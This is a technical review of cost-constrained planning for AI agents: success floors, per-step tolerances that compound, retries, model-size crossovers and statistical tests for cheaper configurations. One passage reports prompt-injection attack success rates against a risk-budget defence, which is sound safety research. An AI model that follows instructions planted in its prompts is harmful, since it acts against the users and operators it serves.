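The method depends on estimates of how often each model succeeds at each subtask. Wang and colleagues added random errors to these estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3, so the planner might treat a true probability of 0.5 as 0.2 or 0.8. The completion rate fell by at most 6 percentage points. Errors in the estimated length of the models' answers, which determines cost and time, did less harm.

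The objective gives no value to unspent money. If a workflow has $10 left and only a 1% chance of finishing, the planner will spend the $10 if doing so raises that chance at all. An operator who would rather keep the money needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum gain in completion probability per dollar.

### Budgets when prices fall

A fixed budget in money also buys better performance over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

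Suppose that the costs of the four plans fall at this rate, and that an operator allows 5 units per task and always uses the most reliable plan within that limit. This year that plan is Medium, which costs 3 units. Next year Large will cost about 3.1 units, so the operator will switch to it. Because the bill will hardly change, nobody will have a reason to review the budget. Yet Medium will by then cost only 0.23 units and complete just one fewer task in a thousand than Large.

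A success floor does not depend on prices in this way. With a floor that selects Medium, the operator would keep the whole saving. But a floor can become outdated too. If better models make a success probability of 0.99 almost free, an agent that minimises cost above a floor of 0.95 will still provide only 0.95 whenever that is even slightly cheaper.

### Success floors and random choices

A floor of 0.95 rules out Small, which succeeds with probability 0.90. Of the plans that remain, Medium is the cheapest, at 3 units. But an operator who may choose at random can do better by using Small for 2/7 of tasks and Medium for 5/7:

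- **Success probability:** 2/7 × 0.90 + 5/7 × 0.97 = 0.95
- **Expected cost:** 2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 3 ≈ 2.43

The mixture saves 19% of the cost and meets the floor exactly. Compared with using Medium for everything, it completes 20 fewer tasks in every 1,000.

Choosing randomly between two plans helps when the success floor falls between their success probabilities. If each plan is a point plotted by cost and success probability, mixing two plans can give any point on the line between them. No single plan has a success probability of exactly 0.95, but a mix of Small and Medium can reach it.

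The same is true in an MDP with many states. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Without a floor or budget, each corner corresponds to a policy with one fixed choice in each state, which may be to give up. A floor creates new corners where it crosses the region's edges, and each edge joins two policies that differ in a single state. With one limit, an optimal policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two choices.

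*Optimising Expectation with Guarantees for Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives an example where the agent has to choose at random. An agent that runs for ever can stay in a safe part of the model, with a long-run payoff of 1, or gamble. The gamble gives a payoff of 9 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The agent must have at least a 0.5 chance of avoiding a negative payoff, and an expected payoff of at least 2. Staying fails the second requirement because its payoff is always 1. Gambling has an expected payoff of 3 but fails the first requirement, because it has only a 0.4 chance of avoiding a negative payoff. An agent that gambles with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays meets both requirements, with a 0.55 chance of avoiding a negative payoff and an expected payoff of 2.5.

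Gaba and Guha also prove that the agent never needs to randomise when the guarantee must hold with probability one. Their method finds suitable policies in polynomial time for both kinds of guarantee.

A success floor allows reliability to fall as far as the floor itself. If an operator who now uses Medium adds a floor of 0.95 as a safeguard and the software then minimises cost, the failure rate will rise from 3% to 5%. With a floor of 0.85, the lowest-cost solution is to use Small for 17 out of 18 tasks and decline the remaining one, chosen at random. The floor should therefore be the success probability the operator wants, not the lowest one they would tolerate.

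A success floor can also be impossible to meet. None of the four plans, alone or mixed, reaches a floor of 0.98, so the linear program has no solution. Software should report this instead of lowering the floor without notice.

The definition of success also matters. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a policy that divides work between a cheap, less accurate model and an expensive, more accurate one, minimising average cost subject to a reliability level that the user chooses. The policy returns a set of possible answers, which is required to contain the right answer whenever some sequence of actions could have found it, so questions that neither model can answer do not count as failures. A policy can therefore meet a reliability level of 0.95 while answering a much lower share of questions correctly.

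### Who receives the worse service

A floor on the average success probability does not protect each user. If the operator chooses randomly between Small and Medium for each request, all users face the same risk before the choice is made, but those who get Small are more than three times as likely to have their task fail as those who get Medium. An optimiser that can distinguish between kinds of task can lower costs further by letting reliability fall where it is expensive to maintain.

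Suppose a support agent receives 90% of its requests in English and 10% in Welsh. Its standard plan uses 2 units of resources and succeeds with probability 0.98 in English and 0.68 in Welsh. A more thorough plan for Welsh requests uses 12 units and succeeds with probability 0.96.

| | Standard plan for all | Thorough plan for Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, English | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Success probability, Welsh | 0.68 | 0.96 |
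| Average success probability | 0.95 | 0.978 |
| Average cost | 2 | 3 |

With an average floor of 0.95, everyone gets the standard plan. About a third of Welsh requests then fail, but this isn't visible in the operator's main reliability figure. The same thing can happen to any group of tasks that is small and expensive to serve.

The remedy is to set a separate floor for each type of task. With a floor of 0.95 for each language, the standard plan is no longer acceptable for Welsh. If the types do not share a budget, the calculation also becomes simpler, because each type can be solved separately. The operator can then set higher floors for types of task where failure does more harm.

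Separate floors use more resources, here 3 units per request instead of 2. They also require enough trial runs of each type to check that the agent meets its floor, which is hardest for the rare types that most need protection. A type can also be too broad. If the agent completes short Welsh requests easily but usually fails at long ones, it can still meet a floor set for Welsh as a whole.

### How task length changes the cheapest model

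Task length affects both reliability and cost. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) asks which language model an agent should use to complete tasks reliably with the least energy, money and time. Its basic model assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability ρ, independently of the others, and that one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. An attempt at a task of L steps then succeeds with probability ρᴸ.

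In their example, a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large model gets 99%, but the small one uses a tenth as much energy per step. For a 20-step task, the success probabilities are 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the agent retries each task until it succeeds, the small model needs 2.8 attempts on average and the large one 1.2.

If each step uses r units of a resource, an attempt of L steps uses r · L, and the amount per completed task is r · L/ρᴸ. The table gives this amount for the two models, with the small model's energy per step set to 1.

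| Steps in the task | Energy per completed task, small model | Energy per completed task, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 56 | 245 |
| 60 | 1,302 | 1,097 |

The small model uses about a tenth as much energy as the large one on the shortest task, but more on the longest. An operator who picks the cheapest model for each call puts cost first at every step, and on long tasks this can reduce reliability and raise the total cost.

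Siraj and Barbati call the length at which the two models use equal amounts the crossover. If model a is less reliable than model b and uses less per step, setting the two amounts equal gives

L\* = ln(r_b/r_a) / ln(ρ_b/ρ_a)

In the example, the break-even task length is ln 10/ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56 steps. The small model uses less energy per completed task below that length, and the large model uses less above it.

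The crossover differs for energy, money and time because the ratio r_b/r_a does. In another example, the crossover between two invented models is about 17 steps for time, 64 for energy and 77 for money. The less reliable model is better on all three for tasks shorter than 17 steps, and the more reliable model is better on all three for tasks longer than 77 steps. Between those lengths, the choice depends on which resource matters most to the operator.

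### Retries and irreversible actions

These comparisons measure cost per completed task, not the share of tasks the agent completes. Allowing more retries raises the expected cost and the probability of completion by the same factor, so the cost per completed task stays the same. Siraj and Barbati therefore add a success floor as a separate condition.

If each attempt succeeds with probability S and the agent may make up to K attempts, it completes the task with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᴷ. To reach a floor β, each attempt must succeed with probability

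S ≥ 1 − (1 − β)^(1/K)

For a floor of 0.9 and three attempts, the required success rate per attempt is 1 − 0.1^(1/3), or about 0.54. A model that fails almost half the time can therefore meet the floor if something detects each failure and the agent can start again.

Many actions, such as sending a payment or a message, cannot be undone, so the first attempt has to succeed with probability 0.9. A model that gets 95% of steps right can then handle tasks of at most 2 steps, compared with 12 if it had three attempts. For a model that gets 99% right, the limits are 10 and 62 steps.

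A success floor can also change which model meets the requirements with the least energy. Siraj and Barbati describe a 40-step customer-service task. With unlimited retries, the model that uses the least energy needs 8.1 watt-hours per completed task. If the agent has only two attempts and must succeed with probability 0.95, each attempt needs a success probability of 0.78. Only the most reliable model achieves that, at 19.6 watt-hours.

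### The pilot study

Siraj and Barbati tested these predictions on 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They ran every model on the same graphics card and measured the card's energy use. In one kind of task, the model kept a running total of a customer's order. In the other, it chose the right tool call for each of a customer's requests, many of which referred back to earlier ones. Each model did 15 tasks of each kind, each 150 steps long. A program checked every step, so a single run showed whether the model would have completed a task of any length up to 150 steps.

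The runs contained 88 crossovers in energy per completed task. For 72 of them, the formula's prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed length. The median difference between prediction and observation was 9 steps for the order task and 4 for the tool task. But many intervals were wide. For one pair of models in the tool task, the formula predicted a crossover at 55 steps and the observed crossover was at 49, with an interval from 23 to 88. Siraj and Barbati estimated the models' reliability from the same runs, so the result shows that the formula describes these data but not that it can predict new ones.

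Smaller models sometimes used much less energy than larger ones and sometimes much more. On order tasks of 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 kilojoules used by the model with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used 39 kilojoules, almost four times the 10.4 kilojoules used by one with 8 billion.

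The kind of task mattered as much as its length. The largest model became the most efficient at about 50 to 60 steps on the tool task, but never did within 150 steps on the order task. An operator therefore has to measure reliability on the tasks the agent will do.

With a floor of 0.9 and a single attempt, the estimated reliabilities allow order tasks of up to about 9 steps for the 3-billion model, 52 for the 8-billion model and 230 for the largest. In the tool task, no model meets the floor beyond about 9 steps. For longer irreversible tasks of that kind, Siraj and Barbati recommend changing the task, for example by asking a person to confirm each action the agent cannot undo.

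### When steps and attempts are not independent

The basic model assumes that errors are independent and final. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than ρᴸ predicts. A mistake can also confuse the agent later, which makes long tasks harder. In the order task, the success rates of several mid-sized models differed from the formula by 0.3 to 0.45 at some lengths, because their errors came later than they would at a constant error rate.

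Siraj and Barbati relax this assumption by replacing ρᴸ with S(L), the measured share of attempts that succeed at each length, which includes the effects of recovery and repeated mistakes. If the two models' resource use stays in the same proportion, the models still cross at most once as long as the ratio of the less reliable model's success rate to the other's keeps falling as tasks get longer. A more general condition covers models whose resource use grows at different rates, as in the pilot, where the smallest models' energy per step rose up to fourfold over 150 steps.

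The measured curves mostly behaved as the theory requires. In 188 comparisons of energy or time between pairs of models, the curves crossed once in 129, did not cross within 150 steps in 11, and crossed more than once in 48. Most of the repeated crossings occurred where the two models were nearly equal, or within the first few steps.

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, and measuring S(L) does not remove that assumption. Suppose an agent always completes the same 54% of tasks and never completes the rest. Its average success probability is 0.54, which is enough to meet a floor of 0.9 with three attempts according to the formula. But retrying the other tasks never succeeds, so the agent still completes only 54%.

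Real agents can be closer to this case than to independence. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent solved 52.9% of issues at least once in five attempts. Given its average success rate, it would have solved 88% if attempts were independent and all issues equally hard. The pilot did not test this, because it calculated the cost of retries from the success rate instead of rerunning failed tasks. An operator who relies on retries to meet a floor should therefore measure how many tasks of each type the agent completes within the permitted number of attempts.

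## How small permitted losses add up

A tolerance is a middle course between strict priority for success and a fixed exchange rate. The operator sets how much success probability the agent may give up to save resources. In the four-plan table, Large has the highest success probability, 0.971. With a tolerance of 0.002, any plan at 0.969 or above is acceptable, and Medium uses the fewest resources of these. Switching from Large to Medium saves 37 units per task but loses one completed task in a thousand.

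A tolerance of δ on the whole run works like a success floor at p\* − δ, where p\* is the highest success probability that any policy achieves. Some policy can always meet this floor, unlike a fixed one, and the floor rises when a better policy appears. The linear program for total expected cost must now require success to be at least p\* − δ instead of exactly p\*. The optimiser will use the whole tolerance if it can. Here it gives 1 task in 70 to Small and the rest to Medium, which brings the success probability to exactly 0.969 and saves another 0.03 units.

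A tolerance doesn't limit resource use. Suppose a new plan succeeds with probability 0.975 and uses 1,000 units. With the tolerance of 0.002, a plan must now succeed with probability at least 0.973. This excludes both Medium and Large, so an operator who uses one plan for every task has to use the new one.

Some methods define the tolerance as a proportion. *Green-LLM* (2025), which allocates language-model workloads across sites, keeps each higher-priority objective within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. For reliability, the permitted loss depends on whether the tolerance applies to the success rate or the failure rate. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time, a 1% relative drop in its success rate raises the failure rate from 3% to almost 4%, while a 1% relative increase in the failure rate raises it only to 3.03%.

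If an operator reviews the agent every month and accepts any saving that lowers success by at most 0.002 from its current level, ten reviews can reduce success from 0.971 to 0.951. Measuring each change against the best available plan instead of the current level prevents this. Losses can also add up within a single run when the agent applies a tolerance at every step.

### Lexicographic value iteration

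Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, lexicographic value iteration. It takes the objectives in order of priority:

1. It computes V₁(s), the best achievable value of the first objective from each state s.
2. For each action a, it computes Q₁(s, a), the value of taking a now and then doing as well as possible on the first objective.
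3. It keeps the action only if V₁(s) − Q₁(s, a) is no larger than a tolerance η₁.
4. It optimises the second objective using only the actions it has kept, removes those that fall more than η₂ short, and passes the rest to the third objective.

The order of priority can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues tested the method on street maps of ten cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with a tolerance of 10 seconds that lets the route include more of those roads. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first, and the car takes a longer route on which it can drive itself.

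The weakness is in the second step. Q₁ measures the loss from one concession, assuming the agent makes no more. But the agent applies the same test in the next state, where it may make another.

### How large the total loss can be

Suppose that the first objective is success, and let Val(s) again be the highest success probability from state s. With a per-step tolerance of e, the agent may take an action if the average Val of the next state is at least Val(s) − e. Each step can therefore lower the average Val by at most e. If every run ends within H steps, the average at the end is the policy's true success probability, because Val is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. For a policy π that starts in state s₀, this gives

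p(π) ≥ Val(s₀) − H · e

Suppose a coding agent has to make 20 edits. A checked edit uses 2 units of resources and always works. An unchecked edit uses 1 unit and has a 0.01 probability of ruining the task. Val is 1 before every edit, because the agent could check all the remaining ones. One unchecked edit lowers Val to 0.99, which a tolerance of 0.01 permits. The agent therefore skips the check every time, because its second objective is to minimise resource use.

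The success probability falls from 1 to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, although no single step breaks its rule. With 100 edits, it falls to 0.366. The bound allows larger losses, with success falling to 0.8 after 20 edits and 0 after 100. The actual losses are smaller because a run that has already failed can't fail again. The full loss can occur when failures appear only at the end. For example, if each of 20 checks looks for a different fault, each fault affects 1% of tasks, and no task has more than one fault, then an agent that omits every check succeeds with probability exactly 0.8.

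The software may not show this loss. The first pass still gives a success probability of 1, because it calculates what the agent could achieve by checking every edit. An operator who takes that number as the reliability of the final policy will miss the 18% failure rate. The operator has to hold the final policy fixed and calculate its success probability separately, for example with the matrix formula for Markov chains.

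### The bound with discounting

Wray and colleagues study runs with no end, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value and γ is a discount factor below 1. A loss of η at every step then adds up to at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ)

To keep the total loss within δ, they set the per-step tolerance to η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, a total tolerance of 10 seconds would allow a tenth of a second at each junction. They describe this as a worst-case guarantee that users can relax in practice.

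The guarantee applies to discounted value, which can differ greatly from success probability. Suppose the agent with 100 edits receives a reward of 1 for finishing, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, so η is 0.001. At the start, the reward's discounted value is only 0.00003, so a 1% risk of losing it easily passes the test. The agent skips the first 78 checks and checks only the last 22 edits. The discounted loss stays well within δ, but the success probability falls from 1 to 0.457. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula gives a per-step tolerance of zero, which restores the strict ordering.

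### A tolerance on the whole run

In *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) apply the tolerance to the whole run. They turn the problem into a series of constrained MDPs. The first stage finds the lowest possible value of the first cost. The next minimises the second cost while keeping the first at or below that value plus the tolerance.

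Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) found in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that removing actions state by state can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, because a local rule can forbid good trades as well as permit too many bad ones. Suppose that the agent with 20 edits has a total tolerance of 0.01, or 0.0005 per edit. Skipping any check adds a risk of 0.01, which exceeds the tolerance per edit, so the per-step rule requires all 20 checks. A tolerance on the whole run lets the agent skip one. If one check uses 1,000 units of resources, the agent can skip that one and save them. The saving could be any amount, so there is no limit to how much the per-step rule can waste.

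As with a success floor, the best policy may have to make random choices. Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best policy that makes no random choices is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

Miura and colleagues compared the best policies with those from lexicographic value iteration. In a search-and-rescue problem with time as the first objective and fuel as the second, the results of value iteration jumped as the tolerance rose, while the best policies traded time for fuel gradually. On one simulated racetrack, value iteration gave up no time for the other objectives, but its results on those objectives were not much worse, so the waste can be modest in practice. These tests measure costs on tasks that the agent can always complete, so they do not show how much a per-step tolerance would reduce task success.

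### Per-step tolerances in recent systems

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, from December 2025, still uses a per-step tolerance. It keeps all actions that are within ε of the best on the first objective, then applies the same test to the remaining actions for each later objective. In its main example, the first objective is the expected cost of the worst single step in a run, and the second is the total cost. The paper gives no bound on the accumulated loss, which by the argument above can reach H · ε on the first objective.

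How much this matters for success depends on the penalty for missing the goal. One experiment in the paper has only the first objective, allows 200 steps and sets the penalty at one million. No ordinary step adds more than 90 to that objective. Adding a second objective with a tolerance of 1 per step could raise the first objective by up to 200, but because the penalty is so large, the probability of missing the goal could rise by only about 0.0003. A penalty of 1,000 would give almost no protection.

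In *AgentRouter*, Paul and Nandy (2026) trained a small classifier to send each step of an agent's workflow to one of four tiers of language models. The correct tier for a training example was the cheapest one whose output quality was within 2% of the strongest tier's. If every step lost the full 2% and the losses compounded, a workflow would keep 92% of its quality after 4 steps and 78% after 12, the shortest and longest lengths in their test. The workflows tested kept 97.3% on average, while costs fell by 71.8%.

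Part of the explanation is that small models do many steps, such as formatting, as well as large models do. The system also sets a minimum quality for the whole workflow, which is 97% of what the strongest model would achieve. If the final quality is lower, the system repeats the failed steps with the strongest model. This happened in fewer than 4% of workflows. In the test, the system measured final quality against the correct answers, but in deployment a language model has to judge it, and any failure that the judge misses will remain.

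Paul and Nandy label each step on the assumption that earlier steps used their own cheapest adequate models. This gives the classifier realistic inputs, but every model in the comparison receives the same input, including any errors from earlier steps, so those errors do not count towards the 2%. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) criticises a related method for choosing labels without running the cheaper version of the task to the end, which is the only way to tell whether the task still succeeds.

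### Dividing the tolerance or tracking its use

The simplest remedy is to divide the total tolerance by the number of steps. If the tolerance is δ over H steps, each step may lose δ/H, and the bound guarantees that the whole run loses at most δ. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, divides its tolerance equally among three kinds of risk over T steps, allowing each kind δ/(3T) per step. It notes that equal division is easy to use but may not be efficient, and that better information can justify unequal shares.

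Adding up the risks of individual steps overstates the total risk only slightly. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calculates that if the total allowance is 1%, failures at different steps are independent, and the plan uses every share in full, the true failure probability is about 0.99%. Far more of the allowance goes unused when a share is too small to let the agent skip a check. With a total allowance of 0.05, each of the 20 edits gets 0.0025, so the agent still has to check all of them.

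The other remedy is to track how much of the tolerance the agent has used. Before each action, the agent calculates how much the action would lower the average Val. It may take the action only if the remaining tolerance covers that loss, which it then subtracts. With a total of 0.05, it can skip five checks and must then do all the rest. Its success probability is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, whether the task has 20 edits or 100. To avoid using the tolerance on small savings early in the run, the planner can include the remaining amount in the state and keep some for later.

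The agent has to subtract each risk it takes from its tolerance for the whole run, even if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, the risks it survives won't count against that tolerance. The same mistake can occur when an agent makes a new plan after every step and each plan receives a fresh whole-run tolerance of 0.01. The agent can then skip the next check while planning to perform all the others, and do the same again at the next edit. The tolerance now applies to each step instead of the whole run, and success can again fall to 0.818.

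A limit can also grow with time. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) defines a general limit on the probability of a collision within T steps as a fixed amount plus a rate multiplied by T. A limit for one task uses only the fixed amount. A rate of 0.01 per step with no fixed amount would permit a 20% risk after 20 steps, so a rate alone offers little protection on long tasks.

The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tracks a shared budget for the risk of harm in an agent's workflow. Before each step, it samples several possible outputs and scores their risk, giving the most weight to the worst. If the weighted score exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated rejections, it ends the workflow with a safe reply.

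In tests with GPT-5.2, attackers who put malicious instructions in the prompt succeeded 48% of the time against the full system and 81% of the time when Pan and colleagues removed the budget constraint. Removing any other component did less harm. But these tests compare a shared budget with no budget, so they do not show how much better a shared budget is than a separate limit for each step.

### Risks that are acceptable only separately

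The moral risk thresholds that Huemer criticises have the same problem. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person, but nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose. A threshold permits the shot if the probability that the skier is innocent is low enough.

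Now suppose two skiers are on separate slopes, each threatening ten people. If the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 3% chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%, so shooting both is impermissible.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole course of action, as a whole-run tolerance does. The second group's rescue then depends on whether someone has already shot a skier on another slope, which seems unfair to that group. An agent's tolerance can likewise permit an unchecked edit early in a run and forbid an identical one later. This is easier to accept because nobody has a claim to an unchecked edit.

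Another reply is that the rule protects each person separately, so if the risk to each skier is acceptable, there is no reason to add the two risks together. This could justify giving each customer's task its own tolerance, but it doesn't justify giving one to each step of a task. All 20 unchecked edits put the same customer's task at risk, so that customer faces an 18% chance of failure.

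## Estimating success rates from trial runs

The calculations so far have all treated the success probabilities as known. A deployer has to estimate them by running each plan many times and counting the successes, so they always contain some error. Under a strict ordering, even a tiny error can lead the deployer to choose a completely different plan.

If Large and Medium were equally reliable, overestimating Large's success rate by one millionth would make the success-first ordering pick Large, which uses 40 units instead of Medium's 3. In an MDP, an error in the last decimal place can make the two-stage method remove an action and every policy that uses it.

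These errors do limited harm to reliability, but there is no such limit on the extra cost they can cause. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the plan with the highest estimate has a true success probability of at least p\* − 2ε. In the worst case, its own estimate is ε too high and the best plan's is ε too low.

A tolerance removes the jump if the operator may mix plans. If g is the amount by which Large's success rate exceeds Medium's, and δ is the tolerance, the permitted mixture that uses the fewest resources gives Medium a share of δ/g of the tasks, or all of them if g is below δ. Small errors in g then change the share only slightly. With a tolerance of zero, Medium's share falls from 1 to 0 as soon as g is positive. An operator who has to use one plan for every task still faces a jump, but at g = δ instead of g = 0.

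### How many runs a comparison takes

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success probabilities of two plans. To detect the difference between them, an operator needs about this many runs of each plan:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). Distinguishing Small (0.90 success rate) from Medium (0.970) takes about 190 runs of each. Distinguishing Medium from Large (0.971) takes about 450,000 runs of each, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. That second test would use about 19 million units, the same as the extra 37 units per task that Large uses, added up over about 520,000 tasks.

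Tests with few runs often miss large differences too. Replacing Medium with Small more than triples the failure rate, but a test with 50 runs of each plan would have only a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

The same arithmetic limits how small a tolerance an operator can enforce. Suppose the current plan and one that uses fewer resources both have a success rate of 0.97. For the test to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop in success rate greater than δ, at the same error rate as before, δ must be at least 2.8 × √(2 × 0.97 × 0.03/n), or about 0.68/√n.

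| Runs of each plan | Smallest tolerance the test can support |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 |

An operator with 1,000 runs of each plan should therefore set a tolerance of about 0.02. This is coarse but sufficient for the four-plan table, because Medium and Large count as equally good and Small is still ruled out. If the tolerance were 0.002, 1,000 runs would be too few to tell whether the chosen plan was within it.

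The formula assumes that each run is a separate task drawn from the work the agent will do. Running the same 20 tasks 50 times each also gives 1,000 runs, but provides much less evidence about how the agent will do on new tasks.

### Learning during the work

An operator can learn from live tasks and drop plans as they prove worse, instead of testing all the plans first. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a random reward each time. In a lexicographic bandit, each reward is a list of numbers in order of priority, such as success and then savings. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) includes a method for a learner who already knows the best arm's average rewards and only has to find out which arm it is, but operators rarely know those averages.

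In *Beyond the Lower Bound*, Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025) start without those averages. Their simpler algorithm, LexElim-Out, gives each arm a confidence width that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials. It always tries the arm with the largest width, and eliminates any arm whose average falls more than two widths below the leader's. It does this for the first objective until only the tied best arms remain, then for the second objective among those arms, and so on.

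For the first objective, the number of trials needed to eliminate a plan grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the plan's shortfall, as in the formula for fixed tests. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the best possible rate for a learner with only one objective. But the guarantee is very conservative. For four plans, two objectives and a 5% chance of error, it allows up to about 1.6 billion trials to eliminate a plan that falls short by 0.001.

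LexElim-Out also requires the operator to enter how many arms tie at each level. Data can't establish this number, because an exact tie always looks the same as a gap too small to detect. If the operator enters 1 when two plans are tied, the algorithm will most likely run forever. If the operator wrongly enters 2 for the four-plan table, the algorithm eliminates Nothing and Small, treats Medium and Large as tied, and picks Medium, so the error acts as an unintended tolerance.

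A second algorithm, LexElim-In, doesn't need to be given the number of ties and uses all the objectives from the start. It assumes that no arm beats the best arm on a lower-priority objective by more than λ times that arm's largest shortfall on a higher-priority one. Suppose that two plans have almost the same estimated success, but one costs far more. If the expensive plan were the best and λ were small, the cheaper plan could save that much only with a visible loss of success. The estimates show no such loss, so the algorithm can eliminate the expensive plan early. This lets LexElim-In beat the theoretical limit for learners that use only the first objective. In simulations by Xue and colleagues, which had exact ties built in, it needed fewer trials than the methods they compared it with.

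In the four-plan table, the assumption holds only if λ is at least 37,000 units, because Medium saves 37 units compared with Large and its success rate is only 0.001 lower. If costs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the minimum is 925. The algorithm then widens its margin for cost to about 3,700 confidence widths, so it learns almost nothing from cost until it has run a huge number of trials. A weighted score also selects Large when a completed task is valued at more than 37,000 units. An operator who knows λ could therefore use a weighted score with any weight above λ and get the same plan, so the assumption brings back the exchange rate that strict priority was meant to avoid.

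The same assumption appears in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to actions described by matrices, such as pairings of agents with tasks. The algorithm filters candidates one objective at a time. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows with the square root of T on every objective, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. The bound for the second objective is larger by a factor of 1 + w, where w plays the role of λ. With the rescaled costs of the four plans, that factor would be 926, so the guarantee would be strong for success but very weak for cost.

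### Checking a cheaper configuration

Operators more often face the simpler question of whether a cheaper model, router or setting is as reliable as the current one. An ordinary significance test can mislead here. Suppose that the current plan succeeds in 48 of 50 runs and a cheaper one in 45. The difference is not significant, but this does not show that the cheaper plan is just as good, because the data are also compatible with a loss of 14 percentage points. With fewer runs, the test would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

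A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the cheaper plan:

1. Before the test, the operator states a margin, the largest loss of success that would be acceptable.
2. Both plans attempt the same tasks.
3. The operator calculates a confidence interval for the cheaper plan's success rate minus the current plan's.
4. The operator switches only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

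With too few runs, the interval is wide and the operator keeps the current plan, so a poor test wastes money but does not reduce reliability. The operator should compare each candidate with the best configuration so far, because the losses in success rate that each margin allows can add up over successive changes.

Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, used this kind of test on 24 versions of a coding model, which differed in size and the precision of their stored numbers. Each version attempted 542 programming tasks on a laptop. A version with 3 billion parameters solved 366, and a more heavily compressed one with 7 billion solved 363. The 90% interval for the smaller model's advantage ran from −2.4 to +3.5 percentage points, so it passed a test that allowed a shortfall of up to 3 points. It also used about half as much energy per solved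 task, 69 joules against 141.

Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the results. This weakens the test, because some margin will always let the cheaper option pass. The two versions disagreed on 93 of the 542 tasks, and at that rate, testing a tighter margin of 1 point with 80% power would take about 10,600 tasks.

Another, slightly smaller version in the same study solved only 7 of the 542 tasks. Its energy use per token ranked 14th of the 24, so a deployer who monitored only resource use would have seen nothing wrong.

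Running both plans on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, since tasks with the same result under both don't show which plan is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, base their test on the tasks where the results differ. If the variant that uses fewer resources is as accurate as the original, it should fail about half of these tasks. If it fails significantly more than half, it has become less accurate. For typical language models, they calculate that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference to about a fifth of what it would be if the pairing were ignored.

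On a suite of about 25,000 questions, rerunning a model or changing its hardware or software altered 1.3% to 2.8% of the results, with no significant loss of accuracy. Lowering the precision of attention calculations reduced accuracy by 0.8 points in a small model and 0.3 points in a large one, and both losses were significant. The number of altered results would have been a poor sign of lost accuracy, because a variant with no loss altered 8.7% of results and the one that lost 0.8 points altered 9.0%.

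A 4-bit version of the large model failed much more severely, with accuracy falling from 57% to 18%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same version did much better in other software. A test result therefore applies only to the system on which the model ran.

### Rare failures and rare tasks

Sometimes a trial produces no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the rate could still be 3%, the same as Medium's. To show that it is below one in a thousand, an operator needs 3,000 runs without a failure.

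Actions that an MDP treats as perfectly safe may also carry some risk. If a coding agent has read 1,000 files without causing a failure, the true failure probability could still be as high as 0.3% per file. At that rate, a run that reads 100 files would fail 26% of the time.

When an operator splits the results by task type, rare types need extra runs. In a random test of 190 requests to the support agent described earlier, only about 19 would be in Welsh. Even if all 19 succeeded, the agent's failure rate on Welsh requests could still be 15%.

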